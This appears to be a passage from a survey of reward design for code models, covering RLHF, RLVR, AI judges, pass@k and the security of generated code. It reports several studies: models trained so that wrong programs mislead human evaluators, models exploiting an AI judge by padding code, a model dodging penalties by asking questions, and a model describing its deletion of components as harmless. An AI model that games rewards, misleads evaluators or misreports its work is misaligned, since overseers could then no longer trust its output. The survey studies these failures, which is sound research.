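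Ten computer science or electronic engineering students, all experienced in Python, then judged programs for 250 sampled problems. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They did not know which version of the model had written each program, and they earned up to $9 for a confident, correct verdict. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed every APPS test.

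Evaluators' approval of the model's programs rose by 14.3 percentage points after training, while correctness barely changed. Their error rate rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. On problems that both versions of the model got wrong, the share of wrong programs that evaluators approved rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Evaluators made more errors despite spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and writing slightly more tests. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training, but with so few evaluators, the increase only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

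The wrong programs had also become harder to judge. They contained fewer helper functions and more complicated branching, so evaluators had trouble following the logic and relied on tests. The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the initial model's typically failed the first. In one case, the trained model's program passed all the evaluators' tests but only 26.8 per cent of the APPS tests. The initial model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the APPS tests, but evaluators could easily find its error because it was in a clearly separate function.

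Training also removed some of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as code that breaks on unusual inputs. One problem was to determine whether a cinema clerk could give change to everyone in a queue. The initial model's program looked at the two people ahead of a customer without checking that there were two, and evaluators noticed. The trained model's program included such a check and passed all five of the evaluator's tests, but it was still wrong.

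### What the misleading programs are evidence of

Wen and colleagues describe their method as RLHF, but a program computed the reward for the coding task, and training did not use human judgments directly. The method was closer to RLVR with a very weak verifier, because code that passed the two simplest tests and failed all the others received the same reward as correct code. The result is therefore evidence about weak test suites at least as much as about human feedback.

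A further experiment supports this interpretation by showing that reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce misleading code. When the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test, correctness rose and evaluators' approval of wrong programs increased much less. Evaluators' confidence also became a better guide to whether a program was correct.

The weak reward doesn't directly explain why the programs became harder to read, because a test gives the same result however clear the code is. A later critique in ICLR Blogposts, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found a possible cause in the training software, which cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each answer to 384 tokens. A program that runs past the limit is incomplete and likely to fail, so the limit may have favoured dense code. The original researchers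 replied that many training setups cut off long inputs and that they had deliberately built flaws into the reward to simulate imperfect supervision.

The ICLR Blogposts critique mainly tested the other half of the study, in which a model answered questions about a story. In the original setup, the reward model never saw the story, and the model in training usually saw too little of it to work out the answer. With a newer model, the full story and better prompts, accuracy rose above 70 per cent and the reward hacking disappeared. The critique did not repeat the coding experiment or the human study. It makes the size of the coding effect less certain but does not refute the effect itself.

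The experiment has other limits. Its model was small even for 2024, and self-contained puzzles differ from changes to a large repository. Professional programmers with more than ten minutes might catch more errors than the students did, though professionals also work under pressure and can become less strict over time.

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied how people review pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change that others review before it enters a project, and a coding agent is a model that can edit files and run commands. Between each reviewer's early and late reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain this pattern better than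 reviewers reasonably learning to trust the agents more, though that is also possible. If developers used such approvals as a reward, later approvals would reflect less checking than earlier ones.

### Tests first, preferences second

Developers rarely rely on human approval alone to train code-writing models. They mostly avoid reward models and instead reward the results of running the program, according to *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026). That method works only for code that can run on its own. Paul and colleagues tested existing reward models on about 8,900 comparisons between pieces of code and found that the models had limited ability to judge anything beyond whether the code worked.

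They then trained new reward models on more than 350,000 comparisons covering correctness, speed, memory use, readability and security. They drew comparisons from GitHub commits, which record developers' changes to a project. When a developer replaced one version of some code with another, the change was evidence of a preference, so nobody had to rate the two versions. *BigCodeArena* (2025) instead collected votes from people and used 4,700 of those votes to test how well reward models judge code with and without seeing the results of running it.

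*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends reserving preferences for secondary goals and, where possible, counting them only when the program works. In the earlier example with five kinds of program, the one that looks right but fails a test would then get no reward.

Commercial developers also combine several rewards. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor rewards its coding model for correctness, brevity and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. Cursor also penalises the model for creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. When problems appeared during training, such as the model writing long chains of reasoning in code comments, the team added rewards for behaviour.

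Small rewards for style can have large effects under GRPO. Suppose eight programs all pass their tests, and one earns 1.01 for slightly better style while the others earn 1. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives that program an advantage of 2.65, the same as if it had been the only one to pass. *Composer 2 Technical Report* cites this problem as the reason for omitting the division. Without it, the program's advantage stays below 0.01, in proportion to the difference in reward.

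### Rubrics and AI judges

Much of the feedback that people once gave directly now comes from AI models following rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. People may write the criteria or provide examples of how to apply them. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers of KAT-Coder, another coding model, wrote a rubric from the model's failed attempts at repairing code. One failure they listed was fixing a bug without rerunning the relevant tests. An untrained AI judge did not apply the rubric strictly, so they used reinforcement learning to train one on attempts that people had marked for violations. The judge's reward can discourage careless work even when the final code passes its tests.

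Web pages need this kind of feedback because a page can run without errors and still look wrong. The Qwen Team (2026), in *The Verification Horizon*, tested judges on 671 web tasks, each with a checklist of about 26 items. The judges ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, with correlations of 0.81 to 0.91, but agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of individual head-to-head comparisons. This low agreement matters for training with GRPO, which compares individual answers to the same prompt.

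The team also found that models could exploit a judge that was given only source code and screenshots, raising their scores by writing longer and longer styling and script code. The researchers replaced this judge with one that planned a series of clicks and other actions, had a browser carry them out, and scored recordings of the result together with the code. Under the new judge, code length stayed stable and the models scored higher on test tasks.

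Adding a rubric to a test-based reward does not reliably produce more working code. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared training on tests alone with training that also scored each answer against a rubric. Adding the rubric did not improve results on two of the four coding benchmarks. Scoring individual steps did better than scoring whole answers on all four, but by at most 1.5 percentage points. The benchmarks measure whether programs pass tests, so their scores would not show any gain in readability.

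AI judges also flag different faults than people do. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) compared the subjects of 2,000 reviews written by an AI system with those of human reviews. Security accounted for 2.0 per cent of the AI reviews and 19.1 per cent of the human ones. Best practices and coding standards accounted for 30.8 per cent of the AI reviews, more than four times their share of the human reviews. The system was commenting on code, not setting rewards, but a judge with the same emphasis would probably improve the tidiness of a model's code more than its security.

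Some judges are too strict. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent judged 300 short programs, which it could run. It accepted none of the 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18.2 per cent). In 168 of its runs, it replaced the program with its own version and ran only that, so it never saw whether the original worked. The students in the 2024 experiment made the opposite mistake and accepted too many wrong programs. A reward based on this agent's judgements would penalise some correct code.

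In the two pairs of models the study compared, the stronger model made fewer of these mistakes. The stronger models rejected 3.8 and 9.4 per cent of correct programs, while the weaker ones rejected about 18 per cent. One judge's results are therefore a poor guide to another's, and a developer has to measure the errors of the judge that sets the reward.

### Feedback from users at work

People still give feedback directly when they use coding assistants, often without rating anything. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 records of senior engineers working with an assistant and used an AI model to label how the engineers responded to each answer. After the opening requests, 20.0 per cent of their replies were negative and only 3.5 per cent were positive. Most of the rest moved on to the next request. The most common complaint, in 56.6 per cent of the negative replies, was that the assistant had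 done the work incorrectly.

The team trained the model on these replies with Span-KTO, a method that directly raises the probability of answers users approved and lowers the probability of those they rejected. It did not train a reward model on them, because a model that keeps improving could learn to exploit the reward model's errors. The resulting model solved 59.8 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repository problems with tests, compared with 54.2 per cent for a model trained to imitate the same records without distinguishing approved answers from rejected ones.

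The negative examples were useful even in ordinary fine-tuning. Removing the rejected answers from the training loss reduced the average score on three benchmarks from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent, while giving them slightly less weight raised it to 44.4 per cent. A rejected answer can still contain a lot of good code. Span-KTO also improved the failed attempts, in which an AI judge found fewer execution errors and less wasted effort.

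Cursor trains its Composer models using users' live responses as a reward. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a training cycle that can produce a new version every five hours. In a comparison on real users, the new version's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied replies.

These gains are small, and such measures can improve for the wrong reason. At one stage, the model began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. This makes bad edits rarer, but it also reduces useful work. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

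### Code quality after release

Measurements of code in real projects reflect everything that went into a model, so they cannot isolate the effect of preference training. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five commercial agents with 4,027 from people working in the same repositories, and followed the accepted changes for 90 days. On several measures of quality and later maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people. An average for "AI code" therefore hides differences between products, which may come from their training, their tools or the tasks people give them.

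Code survival is an appealing measure because it reflects what developers do after living with a change, but code can also stay because nobody has looked at it again, and developers can delete good code when a project's needs change. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) argues that conclusions about how well agents' code lasts depend on how researchers measure it. The same caution applies to Cursor's figure for edits that stayed in the codebase.

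## Which failures does RLVR reduce, and does it add new ability?

RLVR can reduce failures that a demanding set of tests detects, including some that arise only near the end of a long job. Mehta and colleagues describe this in detail for Kimi K2.7 Code, which they trained using reinforcement learning without first doing supervised fine-tuning. They made about one pass over 1,700 expert-written tasks. In 700 of these, the model worked at a command line, and a hidden verifier scored the result against a list of criteria. Other tasks required the model to change real repositories.

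The reward gave partial credit for the requested behaviour but dropped to zero if the model broke any existing behaviour, however many new features it added.

### Results on six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Before | After | 95% interval for the gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing issues in repositories | 731 | 60.1% | 64.8% | −0.2 to 9.7 |
| DeepSWE | Adding features to repositories | 113 | 31.0% | 43.4% | −0.2 to 24.4 |
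| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Command-line work | 89 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 1.8 to 26.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder command-line work | 74 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 2.5 to 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | A revision of Terminal-Bench 3 | 66 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0.6 to 16.5 |
| SWE-Marathon | Building complete systems over several hours | 20 | 5.0% | 25.0% | −3.2 to 42.3 |

The trained model did better on every benchmark, but three of the six intervals for the gain include zero, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon comes from solving five tasks instead of one. The pooled result, which counts the two overlapping versions of Terminal-Bench once, is stronger evidence of improvement. If training had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than once in 1,000 times.

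The gains also extended to conditions not seen in training. No training task resembled SWE-Marathon's long builds, and on two benchmarks the model used agent software that was new to it. Its median attempt also took fewer steps, 98 instead of 150 on DeepSWE and 78 instead of 102 on Terminal-Bench 3.

### Four kinds of failure

Before this training, the model usually came close when it failed. In the researchers' own DeepSWE run, it failed 83 tasks, and the median failed attempt passed 86 per cent of the tests for the requested behaviour. Mehta and colleagues compared attempts at the same tasks before and after training and found that the earlier version repeatedly dropped requirements, tested too narrowly, broke existing behaviour without noticing, and checked its work against false assumptions.

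A task for the Python web framework FastAPI shows how a model can miss a requirement. The specification listed 20 requirements. The eighteenth was for middleware, a component that handles every web request, to keep statistics and offer two methods, `get_stats()` and `reset_stats()`. The starting model built nearly the whole feature with a sound design, but it put both functions at the top level of the file instead of on the middleware object. Sixteen of the 137 tests called them on the object, as specified, and all sixteen failed. The trained model attached the functions to the object and passed every test.

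On a training task graded in the same way, this slip would reduce the reward by about 12 per cent. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would magnify the difference in reward between attempts with and without the slip.

The starting model tested too narrowly in a task where default parameter values had to work in both anonymous functions, such as `func (a = 1)`, and named ones, such as `func f(a = 1)`. It supported only the anonymous form and tested only that form, so its own tests passed and the hidden ones failed. The trained model started with the named-function example in the specification, then looked for cases that might prove its interpretation wrong. Hidden tests encourage this habit because an agent that cannot see how it will be graded does best by checking what the specification requires.

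In another task, the agent had to stop a website's elements from shifting as pages loaded, while keeping everything visible. The starting model stopped the shifting partly by deleting two components, and in its final review it described the deletion as harmless. The trained model first noted what had to stay on the pages.

The last failure occurs on tasks that have no reference answer to check against. The starting model treated a two-dimensional equation as one-dimensional, then checked its solver against data built on the same assumption. The trained model first chose a two-dimensional solution, worked out which input would produce it, and used the pair as an independent check. The check exposed an instability, which the model fixed before submitting.

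These cases come from tasks that the starting model failed and the trained model passed, so the trained model was bound to look better in them. A fair sample would also include tasks that both models failed and tasks that only the starting model passed. Mehta and colleagues also do not count how often each failure occurred before and after training. Silent regressions were probably the least common failure to begin with, because 84 per cent of the failed DeepSWE attempts broke no existing behaviour that the tests covered.

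The researchers ran each benchmark only once and took two of the starting scores from published results. Scores can vary a good deal between runs. In their own DeepSWE run, the starting model scored 26.5 per cent, against a published 31.0. The researchers work for Surge AI, which builds training tasks of this kind, so the company has an interest in the result. They did no comparison run with other tasks or a different reward, so the study can't show that the penalty for regressions made the model more careful with existing code.

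Kimi K2.7 Code already worked as a coding agent and had a mode for reasoning before acting, so its developer, Moonshot AI, had evidently trained it well beyond next-token prediction. It was therefore not strictly a base code model either, and the four failures were still present after that earlier training.

### Measuring ability with many attempts

On Terminal-Bench 4, the starting model solved none of the 66 tasks and the trained model solved five. This looks like new ability, but each model had only one attempt at each task, and the starting model might have solved some of the five on a second or a fiftieth attempt. Researchers use pass@k to tell these possibilities apart. If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails k independent attempts with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so

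pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a model solves problem A in 10 per cent of attempts and problem B in 2 per cent. Training then raises the rate for A to 60 per cent and lowers the rate for B to 0.1 per cent.

| | Problem A, one attempt | Problem B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After training | 60% | 0.1% | 30% | 55% |

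Training gives a fivefold improvement to a user who takes the first answer, but the starting model is better for someone who can run 100 programs and keep any that passes. With 100 attempts, the starting model usually solves both problems, while the trained model usually solves only A.

Researchers don't know p, so they draw more than k programs and work out what share of all possible sets of k include at least one that passes. If they draw ten programs and one passes, pass@5 is 50 per cent, because half of all sets of five include that program.

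A high pass@k at large k suggests that the model had the ability but used it unreliably. With enough attempts, however, even random tokens would form a correct program, so comparisons are meaningful only for a number of attempts that someone might make. Code suits this measure because a lucky guess almost never passes a thorough test suite, whereas it can match the answer to a mathematics problem. Weak tests undo this advantage, since every further attempt is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

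### Evidence that training concentrates probability

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after RLVR at values of k up to 1,024. Two of the trained models write code. CodeR1-Zero started as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and was trained on 12,000 programming problems. DeepCoder-14B started as a model that had learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. As with Kimi, neither starting point was a base code model.

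The trained models did better at small k, but the starting models caught up or overtook them as k grew, as they did in mathematics. Yue and colleagues also list which of about 50 consecutive problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, CodeR1-Zero and its starting model could solve. The starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so training gained one problem and lost four. These numbers are small, and a problem that a model solves very rarely can be missing from such a list by chance.

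Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the starting model was to produce the trained model's answers. On two competition mathematics problems, the trained model's answers resembled those the starting model was most likely to give. The researchers concluded that current RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not teach it new ones. By contrast, training a small model on a stronger model's answers raised its results at every k.

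The formula for the KL-penalised optimum predicts only part of this. Under the formula, training raises the pass rate on every problem that the model sometimes solves, so pass@k should never fall. The fall must come from something the formula leaves out. One possible cause is that all problems share the same parameters, so an update on one problem changes the model's answers to others. Another is that many runs omit the KL penalty, but in one of Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, adding a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

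The length of training also matters. In the same series of mathematics experiments, the first 150 steps of GRPO raised pass@1 on test problems from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent, while pass@256 barely changed, from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent. Another 300 steps added only 3.2 points to pass@1 and lowered pass@256 to 63.9 per cent.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. Suppose a model solves a training problem in one of eight attempts. If that is its true pass rate, it is practically certain to solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on that problem can make success more frequent, but the model can already solve it. The training also keeps narrowing the range of answers the model gives.

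They followed 976 math problems from test sets while training a base model of 7 billion parameters. After training, the model solved 38 of the 265 problems it had failed in all 256 attempts before. It also failed 152 of the 711 it had solved before. Some of these changes are luck, since a model with a tiny chance of solving a problem may succeed in one set of 256 attempts and not in the next. Chen, Zheng and colleagues calculate that five successes in one set and none in the other are unlikely to be luck. Only 3 of the 38 gains meet that standard, compared with 32 of the 152 losses, so the evidence of lost ability is stronger than the evidence of new ability.

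A second experiment is better evidence that RLVR adds new ability. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the starting model's level on the harder benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO learns nothing when all eight attempts fail, but this method still penalised each failed answer. But not all of these problems were beyond the starting model. If it solves a problem 5 per cent of the time, it will still fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time.

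Later work has continued to find losses. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that a model can get little worse on problems it never solves, so the losses occur on those it can solve only with repeated attempts. *LUMOS* (2026) compares RLVR with supervised fine-tuning on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of short Python problems. The two methods had similar pass@1 scores on HumanEval, and supervised fine-tuning's lead grew as k increased. RLVR did better in mathematics.

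### Evidence of new ability

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite result on code in *AceReason-Nemotron*. They started with models of 7 and 14 billion parameters that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The larger one was also DeepCoder's starting model. They trained the models first on mathematics and then on 8,520 coding problems, with tests chosen to cover edge cases. A program earned a reward only if it passed every test.

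The smaller model's pass@1 on a recent version of LiveCodeBench rose from 34.1 to 44.1 per cent. The researchers then drew 1,024 answers to each problem from the models before and after training. The trained model's lead stayed at about 10 percentage points as k, the number of attempts counted per problem, grew to 1,024. The lead should have shrunk if training had only concentrated probability on answers the starting model could already produce. On two versions of the benchmark, the trained model solved 30 and 23 problems that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts.

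Differences in the tests may explain part of the conflict with the DeepCoder result. Chen, Yang and colleagues found incorrect programs that passed the tests in DeepCoder's training set but failed the official ones. When they mixed problems with weak tests into their own training data, accuracy on new problems dropped suddenly partway through training. Tests that rejected correct programs instead caused progress to stop early. Neither study measured how weak tests affect pass@k, so this explanation is a guess.

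Part of the AceReason gain also came from training that involved no programming. The mathematics stage alone raised the smaller model's score on an earlier version of LiveCodeBench from 37.6 to 44.4 per cent. Mathematics problems are very unlikely to have taught it new facts about programming, so it presumably became better at reasoning with what it already knew.

The most striking case of new ability in code comes from an artificial language. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) turned the puzzle game Manufactoria into a programming task. A program in the game sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry, using only two special kinds of component. The researchers invented the written syntax, so no model could have seen it in training data. They used 742 problems of one type for training and 100 for testing. The starting model, with 4 billion parameters, solved none of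 the test problems in 128 attempts at each.

The model learned nothing from a pass/fail reward at first, because every attempt failed and GRPO had no differences in reward to learn from. Sun and colleagues therefore began with partial credit for each test passed. Progress soon stalled, with fewer than 1 per cent of programs passing every test, but these were enough for a pass/fail reward to work. After the switch to that reward, little seemed to change for about 450 steps. Then the pass rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved the whole test set.

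This is hard to describe as better use of an existing solution. Each update can only reweight programs that the current model sometimes writes, but it also changes which programs the model is likely to write next. A series of updates can therefore lead to programs that the starting model would practically never have produced, and here partial credit supplied the intermediate steps.

The new skill had limits. In a separate set of programming tasks on simulating bouncing balls, trained models could handle harder versions and combine skills they had learned separately, but they did less well as complexity grew. They mostly failed when a problem required a different kind of solution.

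*DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle et al., 2026) also starts from problems that a model almost never solves. It trains the model to divide a program into smaller functions, which the model can write separately and recombine. On two sets of contest problems, this method solved problems that ordinary generation did not, once the model could use more than 100,000 tokens per problem. Breaking up the task makes successful programs less rare, so reinforcement learning has something to reward.

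### Why the results differ

The outcome depends on the type of task and the size of the model. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen base models on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, logic and other problems. On competition mathematics, their 7-billion-parameter model lost its lead over the starting model at k = 64, while the 32-billion-parameter model kept its lead throughout. On a logic puzzle that probably appears less often in pretraining data, both trained models solved problems that their starting models did not solve. Sampling with more randomness also improved the trained models' results at large k, so some of the apparent loss of ability depends on how researchers draw the samples. Yue and colleagues tried a similar adjustment, and it closed only part of the gap.

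Tasks with several dependent steps may leave more room for improvement. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Given 64 attempts per question, the trained model solved 81 of 100 such questions and the starting model solved 77. The trained model solved five questions that the starting model had missed, but failed one that the starting model had solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. On mathematics problems without the tool, both models solved 84.

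Supervised fine-tuning on the same training questions reduced the number of two-search questions solved to 73. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine that the fine-tuned model missed and missed only one that the fine-tuned model solved, a difference that is much harder to attribute to chance. Yet Zhai and colleagues describe the improvement as reweighting strategies that the starting model already had. The model trained with reinforcement learning mainly got better at using the information it found.

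This kind of reweighting can amount to a new ability on long jobs. Suppose a job takes 20 independent steps and an agent has a 70 per cent chance of getting each one right. It finishes correctly about once in 1,250 attempts, which most evaluations would record as inability. If training raises that chance to 95 per cent, the agent finishes correctly 36 per cent of the time. Training has only made an existing choice more likely at each step, but the agent now completes jobs it almost never completed before. This would fit the results for Kimi, which had typically done most of the work in its failed attempts.

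Researchers have also looked for evidence of new ability inside models trained on mathematics. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR changes the probabilities of the final output without changing how the model internally represents arithmetic errors. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features (patterns of activity) that had no detectable link with reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end, and interprets them as reasoning behaviours that RLVR built from scratch. Both results could be right, since they concern different parts of the model's activity. A feature could also gain such a link because the model has begun to use something it already had.

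Some of the disagreement is about what counts as new. A language model gives every possible program some probability, so no program is impossible before training. A practical standard is to call an ability new if the starting model would not have shown it in any realistic number of attempts. By that standard, the Manufactoria result is new ability, and the AceReason gains probably include some. Much of the improvement in other RLVR experiments is better reliability.

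### Consequences for suppression

When training mainly concentrates probability on outputs the model could already produce, the old failures remain possible. The starting model in the FastAPI task could write the two functions but put them in the wrong place. Training probably made it more likely to follow each requirement to the end, but it can still drop one. Even a model that drops a requirement in only 1 per cent of its attempts has a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent attempts.

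Concentration can also suppress good outputs. On the problems that trained models lost, rare correct answers became rarer, and the models went from occasionally failing to find the answer to failing nearly every time. Developers who plan to sample many programs and test them all may therefore do better with a version from earlier in the same training run, before the late losses occur.

If training adds a skill, it removes the cause of some failures. The Manufactoria model wrote wrong programs because it could not find correct ones, and after training it could find them for problems of the same type. Its old errors should be less likely to return than errors it was always able to avoid, unless later training erodes the skill or a problem requires a different one.

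Greater ability does not prevent every failure, however. The larger Codex models could write better code than the smaller ones, but they fell further below their own best when the prompt contained bugs. Learning a new skill removes the failures caused by lacking it. When a model can already write the better program but writes a worse one, such as one with short encryption keys, training has to reward the better program. A test suite that never checks key length does not reward longer keys over short ones.

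## Does code that passes its tests become more secure?

Functional tests check that a program works when people use it as intended, but attackers look for inputs that nobody planned for. A model can therefore get much better at passing tests while its code stays as easy to attack as before.

### A program that passes every test

Suppose a website lets customers download reports from a folder, and a model writes this function for it:

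```python
def read_report(name):
    with open("reports/" + name) as file:
        return file.read()
```

The function returns the right text when one test requests `march.txt` and the expected error when the other requests a missing file. But it also accepts `../passwords.txt`, where the dots mean the folder above, so a customer can read files outside the reports folder, a flaw called path traversal. A safe version would work out the full path and reject anything outside the folder. Both versions pass the two tests and receive the same reward, so training towards the KL-penalised optimum leaves the relative odds of the model writing each one unchanged.

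Models can write code that passes its tests but is insecure. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (Dai, Xu and Tao, 2026) describes a task in which DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite had to create a set of text files in a given directory. Its program passed every unit test but never checked the directory's path. This is harmless in a script that programmers run on their own computers, but on a server that accepts paths from strangers, it lets an attacker write outside the permitted folder.

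### Vulnerability rates after post-training

Commercial models go through extensive post-training, which is all the training after next-token prediction. Their code still often contains vulnerabilities when the task makes them possible. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested four of these models on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 Python tasks in real repositories. Each task has separate tests for function and security. DeepSeek-V4-Pro met the functional standard on 81.9 per cent of tasks but the security standard on only 20.8 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored 68.8 and 20.3 per cent, and GPT-5.6-Luna scored 62.5 and 19.0 per cent.

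DeepSeek-V4-Pro thus scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.4 on function and about the same on security. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did worse on both, at 44.1 and 12.4 per cent, so the two abilities are related to some degree. On average, the models also passed 70 to 80 per cent of the individual security tests, which suggests that many of the rejected changes were secure in most respects.

*Broken by Default* used a different detection method to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 500 prompts each. The prompts described realistic programming jobs in five security-sensitive areas, such as password handling and memory allocation. A detector called COBALT searched the resulting programs for risky patterns. Where possible, it then turned the suspected fault into a formula and used Z3, a program that solves logical constraints, to find an input that would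 trigger the fault.

COBALT flagged 55.8 per cent of the 3,500 programs. The rate ranged by model from 48.4 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4 per cent for GPT-4o. It varied far more by subject, from 25 per cent for cryptography to 87 per cent for integer arithmetic. Z3 found a triggering input for 1,055 programs, about 30 per cent of the total. The remaining flagged programs only matched a pattern.

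Even a formal proof depends on its assumptions. The C expression `malloc(n * sizeof(int))` reserves memory for `n` integers. COBALT treats `n` as any 32-bit value and multiplies in 32-bit arithmetic, so a large `n` can wrap around to a small product, and the program later writes past the end of the reserved memory. A typical 64-bit computer would multiply in 64 bits, which no positive 32-bit `n` can overflow here. An attacker would also need some way to set `n`. The researchers ran seven selected findings, and six produced a memory fault or a working attack. But they work for the company that makes COBALT, which has an interest in a high count. Neither their study nor the SusVibes results cover the strongest models of late 2026.

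### Asking for secure code

Telling models to write secure code helped only a little in *Broken by Default*, which repeated 50 of its prompts with an added instruction to follow security best practices, guard against integer overflow and produce code ready for real use. The mean vulnerability rate across five models fell from 64.8 to 60.8 per cent, or ten fewer vulnerable programs out of 250. Mistral Large improved by 12 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't change, and Llama 3.3 70B got 2 points worse. The 50 prompts came from an earlier version of the collection, which also covered security-sensitive work, and the paper doesn't explain how they were chosen. Some of the models were also older, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of Haiku 4.5.

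The researchers then asked each model to review the provably vulnerable programs it had written, and the models recognised 70 of 89 as vulnerable. *Broken by Default* concludes that the models know about these flaws but don't use the knowledge when writing code. If so, the fault would be closer to misalignment than to inability, as Chen and colleagues use those terms. However, the experiment included no secure programs, so a model that called everything vulnerable would have scored 100 per cent. This is a serious gap, because Le and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, when judging source code, flagged 72 per cent of vulnerable cases and also 50 per cent of secure ones.

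More specific advice seems to work better. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) had models write their own warnings about what could go wrong in a task before writing the code. The warnings reduced the targeted weaknesses by only 1.9 per cent on average, but by 12.4 per cent for GPT-4o. The most useful warnings named the weakness, explained how it could arise in that task and described how to avoid it. Smaller models often failed to write such warnings, and some then did slightly worse than with no warning.

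### Base and instruction-tuned models

*Hidden in the Comments* tested four base models and six instruction-tuned models, which had further training to follow requests, on the same ordinary tasks and insecure instructions. The best comparison comes from three pairs, each made up of a base model and a tuned model with the same original training.

| Model family | Ordinary tasks, base | Ordinary tasks, tuned | Insecure instruction, base | Insecure instruction, tuned |
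|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder, 6.7 billion parameters | 4.7% | 3.0% | 87.7% | 85.0% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 4.6% | 3.6% | 88.4% | 84.7% |
| Granite 4.0, 3 billion | 4.4% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 84.1% |

The tuned model wrote vulnerable code slightly less often in every pair and in both conditions, but on ordinary tasks only Granite's improvement is clearly larger than chance would produce. Across all ten models, the two groups' rates overlapped. The tuned models' rates ranged from 1.7 to 5.1 per cent on ordinary tasks, where a tuned model had the highest rate of all ten, and from 77.6 to 88.6 per cent with an insecure instruction.

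This pattern makes sense if tuning mainly teaches a model to follow its context. Such training would not teach it to refuse an insecure request that looks like normal programming. The study doesn't identify which stage of tuning produced the differences, so it is not a test of RLHF or RLVR in particular. It covers only open models of up to 13 billion parameters, and developers of large commercial models may train more heavily for security.

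The low rates on ordinary tasks are consistent with the 55.8 per cent in *Broken by Default*, because most of those tasks gave the models little opportunity to write a vulnerability, while every prompt in *Broken by Default* came from an area where mistakes are dangerous. The choice of tasks can change the rate much more than the choice of model does. The tasks also differed between the two conditions in the table, so the gap between them overstates the effect of the insecure instruction.

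### The missing experiment

A direct test of RLVR's effect on security would train a model with functional tests as the only reward and count the vulnerabilities in its code before and after training. None of the studies discussed here reports that experiment. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) describes a planned comparison of training with and without a security reward but leaves it for later work. Two other studies include runs that come close to this experiment.

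Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with rewards for writing secure code and for keeping the length, structure and format of its original answers. When they removed the security reward, about 48.1 per cent of the model's code was secure, compared with 47.6 per cent before any training. Its functional score rose from 57.3 to about 59.7 per cent. The small change in security is consistent with the idea that rewards that ignore security don't affect it, but the remaining rewards also favoured code that resembled the model's original answers, so they would have discouraged large changes of any kind.

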